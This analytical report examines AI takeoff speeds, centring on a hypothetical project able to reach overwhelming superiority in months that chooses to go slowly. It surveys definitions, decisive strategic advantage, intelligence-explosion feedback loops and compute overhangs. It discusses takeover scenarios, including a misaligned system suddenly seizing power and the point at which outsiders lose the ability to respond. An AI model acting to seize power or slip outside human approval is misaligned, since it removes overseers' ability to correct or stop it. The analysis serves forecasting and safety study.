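# Being able to take off fast and choosing not to: how unused ability affects the strategy of AI takeoff

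## What does it mean to be able to take off fast without doing so?

Writers on artificial intelligence use "takeoff" for the transition from AI with roughly human general ability to AI far beyond it. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long this transition would take. Proposed answers range from minutes to centuries, and most of the debate since has been about which is right.

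Suppose a company or government laboratory could go from human-level AI to overwhelming superiority over everyone else in a few weeks or months, but decides to spread the work over several years. This would be a slow takeoff in terms of elapsed time. A rival who knew the project could go much faster might not find the slow pace very reassuring.

### How fast, and why it matters

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, as summarized in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Usage has since loosened. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, a jump that takes some months counts as fast, though Bostrom would have called it moderate.

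The main reason to expect takeoff to last weeks rather than generations is a feedback loop that many writers call an intelligence explosion. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, each improvement adds to the labour that produces the next one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, includes the view that such a loop could squeeze years of progress into months or weeks. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar case for science and technology at large, where decades of development could fit into years or months. But Grace wrote out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and thought that it did not hold. She thought the most disputable step was the one from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself.

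The speed of a takeoff matters because it determines whether anyone else can respond. Bostrom wrote that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost" (quoted in a 2020 reader's summary of *Superintelligence*). The takeoff could be over before a parliament can pass a law, and engineers who find a flaw in an AI system may have no chance to repair it if the system surpasses their abilities the same week. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that a fast takeoff would leave very little time to work out how to control such a system if people had not already done so.

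Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew two pieces of advice from this. People with any influence should generally push for a slow takeoff, because it probably preserves the existing balance of power for longer and leaves more time for safety work. But safety researchers should generally prepare for a fast takeoff, because so little work will get done in that case that each extra piece counts for more. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) instead favours a takeoff lasting minutes to days, provided that the AI's design is correct, though it acknowledges that a more gradual one may give people a chance to step in if the design has serious flaws.

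In most of these arguments, clock time is a proxy for whether other people can see what is happening and act before it is over. The 2026 survey's question about takeoff covers both how quickly capabilities will improve and whether the improvement will be "observable in time to respond".

### Jumps and advantages

A fast takeoff can be continuous. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of a forecasting model by Tom Davidson, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away. Progress in Davidson's model is continuous, but AI goes from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within a year after that.

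People usually use "discontinuous step" to mean a jump far above the earlier trend, and rarely to mean a break in the mathematical sense. The clearest measure of such jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which counts how many years early an advance arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new device now reaches 800, it has delivered 100 years of progress in five, so it arrived 95 years early.

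Using this measure, AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found that 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest, around 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, but brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

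How far ahead of the trend a jump appears depends a good deal on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The SS *Great Eastern*, an enormous nineteenth-century civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens more sharply. A big jump also does not always bring power. The *Great Eastern*, for example, did not upset the balance between navies. The jumps that matter for strategy are those that give their maker a large advantage before others can respond, and the term "discontinuous step" is most useful for those.

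Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the most extreme advantage of this kind, a lead in technology and other respects that is "sufficient to enable" the project or AI that holds it to dominate the whole world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes dominating the world from destroying it, since domination may require being safe from every existing or future attack, while destruction does not.

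The advantage depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else rather than on a fixed score, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how states might deter one another from building superintelligence. On its account, China would probably keep its standing if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's, even if the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier. But a small lead may grow once one side has automated AI research.

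### Having an ability and using it

Bostrom's definition uses the word "enable", so it describes what the holder could do and leaves open what the holder will do. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) made this explicit while arguing against a different claim, that a gradual takeoff with many projects close together would leave nobody in a position to dominate. He imagined a future that resembles the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A great power with a 30-year technological lead over the rest of the industrial-era world could probably have conquered it. At the higher speed, the same lead shrinks to between about four months and three years, and he thought a leading AI project might well have a lead that long.

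Kokotajlo estimated a chance of at least 30% that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage "if they so choose". He added that whether they use that ability "is another matter". He did not expect a human group to take over the world, and suggested that a group whose AI followed its intentions might instead use its power for something like helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

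He later withdrew the main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. If two identical cars accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research pushes every project, the gap in time shrinks dramatically. A project can therefore accumulate more and more private discoveries while its rivals need less and less time to catch up. This makes a decisive lead harder to keep than he had thought, especially for a project that produces only a small share of the world's progress.

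The distinction between having the advantage and using it still held after the correction. He wrote in the review that a decisive strategic advantage means only that some faction is at some point able to take over the world. That faction might be "too cautious or too ethical to try", or it might try and fail through bad luck.

Bostrom's chapter on the subject had already separated the two five years before Kokotajlo did. It distinguishes the question of whether a project would gain such an advantage from the question of whether the project would use it to become the single power that makes the world's decisions. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article that draws heavily on the chapter, gives the example of the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and never used them to impose a world government. The distinction may well predate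 both writers.

Both men had in mind a project that already holds overwhelming power. A project that could take off fast and does not is at an earlier stage, since it could build a superintelligence quickly but has not built one. The 2017 note on hard takeoff points out that takeoff speed refers to how fast the AI's intelligence changes, not how fast the world around it seems to change. A laboratory that built a superintelligence in a month and then kept it idle and secret would therefore have taken off fast, even if the outside world noticed nothing. In a project that holds back, the AI really is improving slowly.

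A project has a latent ability to take off fast if it could do so by choosing to, whether or not it ever does. The exercised takeoff is the one that actually happens, at the pace people choose.

### Projects A and B

In a hypothetical case, Project A has just reached human-level AI. At full speed it could reach overwhelming superiority in 3 months, but it chooses to take 36. Project B needs 6 months to reach A's current level. Everyone outside A, including B, needs about 5 months to notice a fast step and respond effectively. None of these numbers is a forecast.

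If A goes at full speed, it finishes two months before anybody can act and three months before B reaches A's starting point. Both this takeoff and the 36-month version are moderate on Bostrom's scale, since both fall under "months or years". In the table, however, "fast" is relative to the outsiders' five months, so the full-speed takeoff is fast and the 36-month one is slow.

| | The passage goes fast | The passage goes slowly |
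|---|---|---|
| **A is able to go fast** | A runs at full speed and finishes in 3 months, too soon for outsiders to respond | A holds back and takes 36 months, but could switch to full speed on any day |
| **A is not able to go fast** | Empty | A takes 36 months because it cannot do better |

The lower left cell is empty because whatever a project does, it was able to do, even if the speed came as a surprise. If engineers start a round of training hoping for a modest gain and have something overwhelming ten weeks later, they had the ability to take off fast without knowing it.

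In the upper left and lower right cells, A's ability and pace agree, so either one shows how long governments have and how worried B should be. The two give different answers only when A could go fast but goes slowly. At its actual pace, A leaves outsiders 31 months to spare, but if it decided to go as fast as it could, they would be two months short, counting from the day it decided.

Suppose the slow route covers the same ground as the fast one at a twelfth of the speed. After a year, A has covered a third of the distance and could finish the rest in two months at full speed. After two years, it could finish in one. Outsiders can use those years to prepare, and perhaps to shorten their own five months, but unless they do, the longer A holds back, the less warning they will have if it speeds up.

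A also loses much of its lead by holding back. In six months of slow work, it gets only as far as it would have in two weeks at full speed. By then B has reached A's starting point. If B has the same ability and does not hold back, it will finish in month 9, and A can stay ahead only by switching to full speed within about two weeks of B doing so.

Outsiders may not know whether a project is unable to go faster or is choosing not to. In both cases they see three years of steady progress, but only a project that is holding back could finish within a season.

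## How do the usual definitions of takeoff classify a project that holds back?

In 2020 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, compiled a list of around a dozen definitions of takeoff, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. He did so because people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Few of these definitions seem to have been written for a project like A, which could finish in 3 months but takes 36. Some depend on the pace that A chooses, and others on what an AI system would be able to do.

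### Elapsed time

The simplest definitions measure the time between two levels of AI ability. By these definitions A's takeoff is slow, and a project that could go no faster would get the same result, because the measurement doesn't depend on the fact that A could have taken only three months.

The classification also depends on whether one times A's progress or the world's, because A's restraint slows only its own takeoff if another project doesn't hold back. If B has the same ability as A and uses it, the world goes from its first human-level AI to overwhelming superiority in 9 months, when A has covered only a quarter of the distance.

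Some writers would measure takeoff in something other than calendar time. Tobias Baumann, whose proposal is on Barnett's list, allows for "economic time", which adjusts for how fast the economy is growing, and "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* would count the useful safety work that people can do during the passage. These measures would give different figures for A's 36 months, but they would still apply to the passage that A actually makes.

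Barnett has defended the idea of a "continuous" takeoff, in which powerful AI develops roughly as one would have expected from past progress. Whether a project that holds back can have a continuous takeoff depends on which period of past progress one extrapolates. If AI was improving quickly until A slowed down, A is now below the old trend, and a later sprint might only bring it back up. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the slow years would call the same sprint an enormous jump.

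### World output

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth. He called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy has recently taken more than twenty years to double. So in a slow takeoff, people live through several years of extraordinary growth before output doubles in a single year.

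This test doesn't depend on whether A could go faster, and it depends less than one might expect on how long A's passage takes. Suppose world output grew 3% a year until A reached human-level AI, and the first one-year doubling starts when A finishes. The four years before that doubling are then one ordinary year and the three years of A's slow passage. For output to double over those four years, it has to grow by about 25% a year throughout the passage. That might happen if A sells its systems widely, and the takeoff is then slow. If A keeps them in the laboratory and growth stays near 3%, the takeoff is fast, although it also lasted three years.

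If A runs at full speed, the classification depends almost entirely on what happened in the years before. If weaker AI systems had already doubled world output over four years, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though outsiders had no time to respond to its last three months. If every capable project held back for good, there might never be a one-year doubling. Barnett points out that the test allows this third possibility, which he calls "no takeoff".

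Christiano discusses something close to A's case in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff. He says that a hard takeoff is very likely if people decline to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day become willing. He generally expects a gradual takeoff, so he seems to assume that people use each generation of AI more or less as they get it. Yudkowsky forecast that world output would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from having much effect on the economy. If Yudkowsky is right, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test whether or not any one project holds back.

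Output is a useful measure because there are records of it, whereas nobody could compile records of how fast past economies would have grown if people had tried harder. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* turns Christiano's test into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in eight years and then doubles again in two, the ratio is four. Davidson calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. He calculates that the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of between two and three, and that every doubling since has had a ratio below two. AI Impacts found that there may have been a ratio above four around the agricultural revolution.

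The measurements are less decisive than this suggests, though. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily and still barely affect the economy until it was about to become transformative. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. It slightly more than doubles in the four years before that, so the case only just counts as slow. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%, with most of that in worlds close to the boundary. He also thought it fairly likely that the same events would count as fast or slow depending on how one values AI research relative to other intellectual work.

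Kokotajlo's more basic objection is that economic output may move too late to matter. He argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, could come years before growth picks up, because winning a war or a political struggle may take less time than building factories and getting new products past regulators. In one of his scenarios, superpowers in a sort of cold war keep most of the best AI research to themselves, so the economy could accelerate but does not. The same would be true if A never sold its systems.

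In another scenario, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI can neutralise the government's opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy. The point of no return passes quickly, yet world output still doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

His historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up until around 1850. I think the example is weaker than it looks, because world figures can hide changes in the leading countries. Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, so someone watching Britain might have noticed the change much earlier.

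Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions people hope it will bring, such as small failures to learn from, widespread concern about AI risk, and progress spread over many projects before the point of no return. Three years of restraint by A gives all of these some time to develop, but it is unclear when the point of no return falls. For outsiders who would have to stop A by law or force, it may have passed on the first day, because from then on A could finish two months before they were ready. A's managers can still change course for as long as they control the project.

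### Capabilities, impact and the word "readily"

Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities, which is how quickly AI systems improve, from the takeoff of impact, which is how quickly they change the world. Output figures don't separate the two. Regulation and safety concerns could keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades, so that capabilities take off fast and impact slowly. Capabilities could also take off slowly and impact fast, for example if regulation prevents nearly all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system suddenly seizes power. Davidson thinks that impact is probably more important but harder to forecast.

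The split works well for a laboratory that builds a superintelligence quickly and then keeps it idle, because its capabilities take off fast and its impact does not. But A slows down the building itself, so both of its takeoffs are slow, just like those of a project that could not go faster.

Davidson's measure of capabilities comes closer to A's case. He uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. According to a footnote in his summary, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, AI can readily perform a task if it would be profitable for organisations to make the necessary changes to their engineering and workflows, and if they could do so within a year by making it a priority. Bookkeeping would therefore count towards the share if firms could profitably hand it to AI within a year, even if they preferred to keep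 their bookkeepers.

This doesn't settle A's case, for two reasons. The definition covers the work of putting an existing AI to use, and A has not yet built the systems that it could build. Davidson's main measure also runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, so it ends roughly where A's passage begins. But one could easily adapt the wording to say that a project can readily reach overwhelming superiority if it could get there within a stated time by making this its priority.

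### Thresholds

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks Bostrom's start and end points are badly chosen. He considers "human-level" a poor concept and "superintelligence" ambiguous, since it could mean either far better than individual people or far better than humanity combined. He suggests it is more practical to ask whether a system can match an average human engineer in at least one messy, real-world area of science, and whether it is strong enough to prevent any competing system of its kind from being deployed in future.

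Both questions are about ability, so a system that could block every competitor has passed the second threshold even if its owners never let it block anyone. A's current systems have not passed it, and at A's chosen pace they will not for 36 months. The answer is different if the question is about the project instead of its systems. At full speed, A would finish before B reached human-level AI, so A could probably prevent B from deploying anything. A project that needed 36 months could not block B until it had finished.

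Yudkowsky would probably say the two questions are hard to separate. In the 2021 debate, he argued that an AI able to transform the world quickly despite bureaucratic resistance would already be able to improve itself explosively if its operators let it run longer. The operators would be relying on having "politely asked it not to FOOM, please" ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's power).

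Barnett's definition of foom combines ability and pace. A foom happens if, while humans are still mostly in charge, a single AI or group of AIs quickly becomes much more powerful than the rest of civilisation combined. "Much more powerful" means that it could easily win a conflict, even if none occurs. "Quickly" means that others either fail to notice until it is too late or could not prevent it even if they wanted to. The definition sets no number of months. Three months would be quick for A, because outsiders need five, but 36 months would not. So A's slow passage is not a foom, although A could turn it into one.

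Barnett also gives a reason to doubt that the gap between ability and pace will often be large. He expects that regulation or deliberate caution that slowed the deployment of AI would also slow the creation of AI capable of a foom, particularly by limiting how fast companies can increase their spending on computing power. That seems plausible for industry-wide caution, but it is less convincing for a project like A, which already has the computing power and has chosen not to use it at full speed.

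### An ability test

Barnett's idea of "quickly" becomes a test of ability when applied to the pace the project could choose. A scenario is latently fast if the leader's full-speed time is shorter than others' response time. In the example, A needs 3 months and the outsiders need 5, so the scenario is latently fast even if A plans to take ten years.

| | A holds back (36 months) | A goes at full speed (3 months) | A project that can go no faster (36 months) |
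|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, against a 5-month response | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| Christiano's output test | Slow or fast, depending on growth; no answer without a one-year doubling | Depends mostly on growth in earlier years | Same as for A holding back |
| Davidson's capabilities takeoff, extended past human level | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| Barnett's foom | No | Yes | No |
| Bensinger's threshold of blocking competitors, applied to the project | 3 months away | 3 months away | 36 months away |
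| Ability test | Latently fast | Latently fast | Latently slow |

Only the last two rows distinguish A from a project that can go no faster.

A's class depends on the numbers. If outsiders could respond in 2 months, A would be latently slow, because they could stop it even at full speed. The same would be true if outsiders still needed 5 months but A needed 8 at full speed. If an effective response meant negotiating a treaty over 48 months, A's passage would be too quick for outsiders even at its chosen pace, and holding back would have gained them too little time. With A's figures, ability and pace give different answers only when the response time is between 3 and 36 months. "Others" will often include some whose response times fall within that range and some whose do not. A rival's intelligence service might act within weeks, while a legislature needs years.

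The class can also change without A doing anything new. Suppose the version of A that needs 8 months at full speed also spreads the work evenly over 36. After 13 and a half months, it has 5 months of full-speed work left, and from then on it could finish before outsiders responded. Little work remains in the last months of any takeoff, so even a project that can go no faster will become latently fast if outsiders have not used the earlier months to prepare. It therefore makes sense to classify a scenario at the start of the passage and again as it goes on.

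The test also needs some limits on "could". Almost any project could go faster if it were willing to break every law, ignore every risk and seize its competitors' computers. A reasonable reading is that A "could" go at full speed if the staff and computing power it controls now would be enough, were it to make speed its priority. Under that reading, a legal speed limit that A could ignore does not remove the ability, but a limit on the chips A can get might.

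### Evidence for a pace that nobody chose

The strongest objection to the ability test is that nobody can check the result. If A takes 36 months, that duration will be on record, but the 3 months it could have taken will not. A's own engineers might be wrong about the 3 months, and if the true figure was 9, the scenario was latently slow all along. Outsiders have even less evidence, since steady progress looks the same whether or not A is holding back. By contrast, a bet on whether a four-year doubling will come before a one-year doubling can eventually be settled.

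Such evidence comes late, because we can tell how long a takeoff lasted only when it is over, and Davidson warns that signs in the economy may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. In the growth model he uses, even unlimited intellectual labour raises output only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more physical capital. He therefore puts most weight on measures of capability, although he admits that most of them are not straightforward to measure today.

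People can also use a model to estimate a pace that nobody has chosen. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, getting from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes about 12 years if only human investment drives progress, and about 5 years once he includes the effects of AI automation. The 12-year figure is roughly how long it would take if people built the systems but did not put them to work, so the 7-year gap is an estimate of how much that kind of restraint would slow takeoff. The estimate depends on a model that leaves out delays in deploying AI and assumes smooth progress, but a government could have it before takeoff started.

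The better definition depends on what one wants to know. For predicting when wages, prices or tax revenues will change, the takeoff that actually happens is what matters, and output is a sensible measure of it. A government that wants to know how much warning it would get if A decided to stop holding back needs the ability test, even if the inputs are rough.

### The trouble with "slow"

Even without a project like A, many people find the term "slow takeoff" confusing. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon says he had long assumed the term meant a takeoff that took more calendar time, whereas people who followed Christiano meant a smooth one. A smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time, because AI systems start to speed up AI research earlier. Raemon worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and conclude that they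 have plenty of time, and he proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

The label "slow" can be misleading. Christiano's slow takeoff could be over within a few years, and Davidson, whose median estimate is about three years, considers "slow" a misnomer, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Barnett's list includes a Hansonian "slow" takeoff, but the economist Robin Hanson thinks AI could make the world economy double in a matter of months. The label fits his view only because he does not expect one project to leave all the others behind.

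Calling A's takeoff "slow" is also misleading because the word correctly describes the 36 months it takes but leaves out the 3 months it could take. Raemon's terms do not solve this, since A's progress is smooth for as long as it holds back, but they help describe what happens if it stops holding back. He calls a takeoff sharp when people do not seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end. A project that kept its AI systems out of its own research for two years and then set them to work on it would fit that description, even if its progress had been smooth for those two years.

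## What would give a project the ability to leap, and how large could the leap be?

So far, this report has assumed that Project A could make its leap in three months. To move that fast, a real project would need its AI systems to do most of the research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development.

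### Three feedback loops

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, training data and other techniques used to build the next AI systems. In the chip technology loop, they take over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, so that existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and the whole supply chain behind them, including the mining of raw materials.

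| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model, much less to improve an existing one | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print a stock of new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

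The last column measures effective computing power, which treats better software as if it were more hardware. An algorithm that does the same job with half the computation doubles effective computing power. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has produced about one jump in ability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the software loop alone might have room for four more such jumps. Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the odds don't account for regulation or conflict.

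Only the software loop could stay in reserve and then start quickly. A project with human-level AI already owns the chips and algorithms it needs, and does the work in its own data centres. The chip loops depend on factories that mostly belong to other companies, many of them in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A could hold a finished chip design in reserve, and factories can start printing a new design within weeks. But printing as many chips as already exist would take roughly a year, and the outsiders in the example need only five months to respond.

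The software loop is the one a project could switch on fastest, but also the one least likely to keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues find several outcomes fairly plausible, including one where the loop runs out after a thousandfold gain and further progress has to wait for chips, and another where it delivers at least a millionfold gain within months. They think a takeoff in minutes or days is now very unlikely, since computing power is limited and training takes time.

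### Does the software loop speed up or slow down?

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for quality to double, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI systems are also twice as productive after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

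At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the second takes 27 days, the third takes 24, and the infinite series adds up to about nine months. At r = 0.8, the factor is 1.19, so the second doubling takes 36 days and later ones take even longer.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Gain in the first five months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
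|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14-fold | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 32-fold | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 110-fold | 6 months |

For outsiders with five months to respond, the length of the first doubling matters at least as much as whether r is above or below one, which is the subject of most of the debate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an estimate that better software currently doubles training efficiency about every four and a half months. At that pace a 14-fold gain takes about 17 months. A project whose AI cut the doubling time to a month would be far ahead of the trend within half a year, even if each doubling was already taking longer than the last.

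For A to make a thousandfold gain in three months at r = 1.2, its first doubling would have to take roughly two weeks, so automation would have to speed up software progress nearly tenfold at the start. Nobody knows whether a thousandfold gain, about the size of the jump from one GPT generation to the next, would amount to overwhelming superiority over everyone else.

### What the simple model leaves out

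Software can't become infinitely good in nine months. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers what happens if each round of improvement takes some minimum amount of time. Progress accelerates until rounds take only that minimum, then continues at a very fast but steady exponential rate until it approaches the limits of the technology.

Suppose r is 1.2, the first doubling takes a month and no doubling can take less than half a month. The first thousandfold gain then takes 6.6 months, compared with 6.3 without that limit, and a trillionfold gain takes about 22 months instead of nine. Such a limit would shrink the largest leaps but barely affect a single GPT-sized one.

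Training runs are a more serious obstacle. A new leading model takes around three months to train, so A's full-speed passage would leave time for about one run. The rest of the gain would have to come from post-training enhancements, which improve an existing model through fine-tuning or better ways of using it. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that selected enhancements are equivalent to having 5 to 30 times as much effective computing power, which is a large gain but well short of a thousandfold.

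Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and adding AI researchers does not add chips. One formula discussed in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* implies that software progress would speed up only about 30-fold, however many AI researchers there were and however capable. This is not much of a limit for A. At 30 times the current pace, software would double every four or five days, and a thousandfold gain would take about six weeks if A could keep up that pace.

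Other assumptions imply a much smaller leap. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Chan and colleagues interpret the result to mean that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that they do, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones.

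### Current estimates of r

The most quoted estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. They compared the number of papers in three areas of AI with the rate of software progress in each. Their central estimates of r fall between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below one, including one that runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

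Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated from the average of these estimates that AI progress would be ten times faster than today about 17 months after full automation, if nothing else slowed it down.

The calculation assumes, based on the same data, that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. This seems doubtful to me because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, as in the simple model above, a tenfold speed-up would take around 23 months with the same r of about 1.4.

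Ho and Whitfill are sceptical of their own numbers. They tried replacing paper counts with OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power, and the inputs they list for this imply an r of about 0.96. They also considered a case in which experiments need computing power but extra labour can partly make up for a shortage. If, as they guess, about two thirds of research spending goes on computing, this cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, which puts them all below one.

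Tadepalli (2026) gives a newer estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that the usual model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If capability improves too slowly, the tasks that only humans can do limit progress. If efficiency improves too slowly, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks.

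His central estimate of the return to research effort is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better modelling cannot close this gap, because the published figures for efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. Even if 1.07 is right, it implies much slower progress than 1.2 does. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes one month, the whole series takes about 23 months instead of nine.

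### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives an idea of how close one company is to having AI do its research. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

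Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also lists 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

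New ideas still come mostly from people. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited humans with every core idea. Some said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

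Anthropic's figures also support this. The company reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues, who cite these figures, think AI systems could automate most of this work within a few years.

None of these figures measures r, which describes what happens after the loop closes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the loop is now, while people are still part of it. In its calculation, progress would become self-sustaining if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has made research around 9% more productive, though that figure has been rising lately. So, judging by the public evidence,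 probably no project could take off fast through software alone in September 2026. The calculation is rough, and it does not cover models that companies keep to themselves.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that regulation or slow adoption may keep humans doing research that AI could do equally well at the same cost. A project could acquire a latent ability to take off fast in this way. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), whether the self-improvement loop is closed depends on the whole development process, not just on how autonomous the AI is. A laboratory with very capable AI could keep the loop open by requiring people to choose and approve every experiment, and close it later by dropping that rule. The switch would probably take time, because an organisation built around human reviewers would have to find out which checks it can do without.

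The leap might also be uneven across abilities. AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that this skill might not carry over to the broader abilities that matter in the economy. Presumably it might not carry over to abilities that matter in a conflict either. A project with a very fast software loop might then build an AI that is excellent at AI research but not at much else.

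### Why the possible leap can grow during a wait

An overhang is unused resources that would allow a sudden gain once put to use. The clearest example is the chips that AI companies already have. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough of them to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. So if AI matched expert researchers while using no more computing power than today's agents do, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

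In practice a project could not use all its chips this way. Some of them serve paying customers, who would notice if the service stopped, and chips that are running AI researchers can't also run those researchers' experiments. But even 1% of 20 million would be 200,000 researchers, and they could start work without anyone building a factory.

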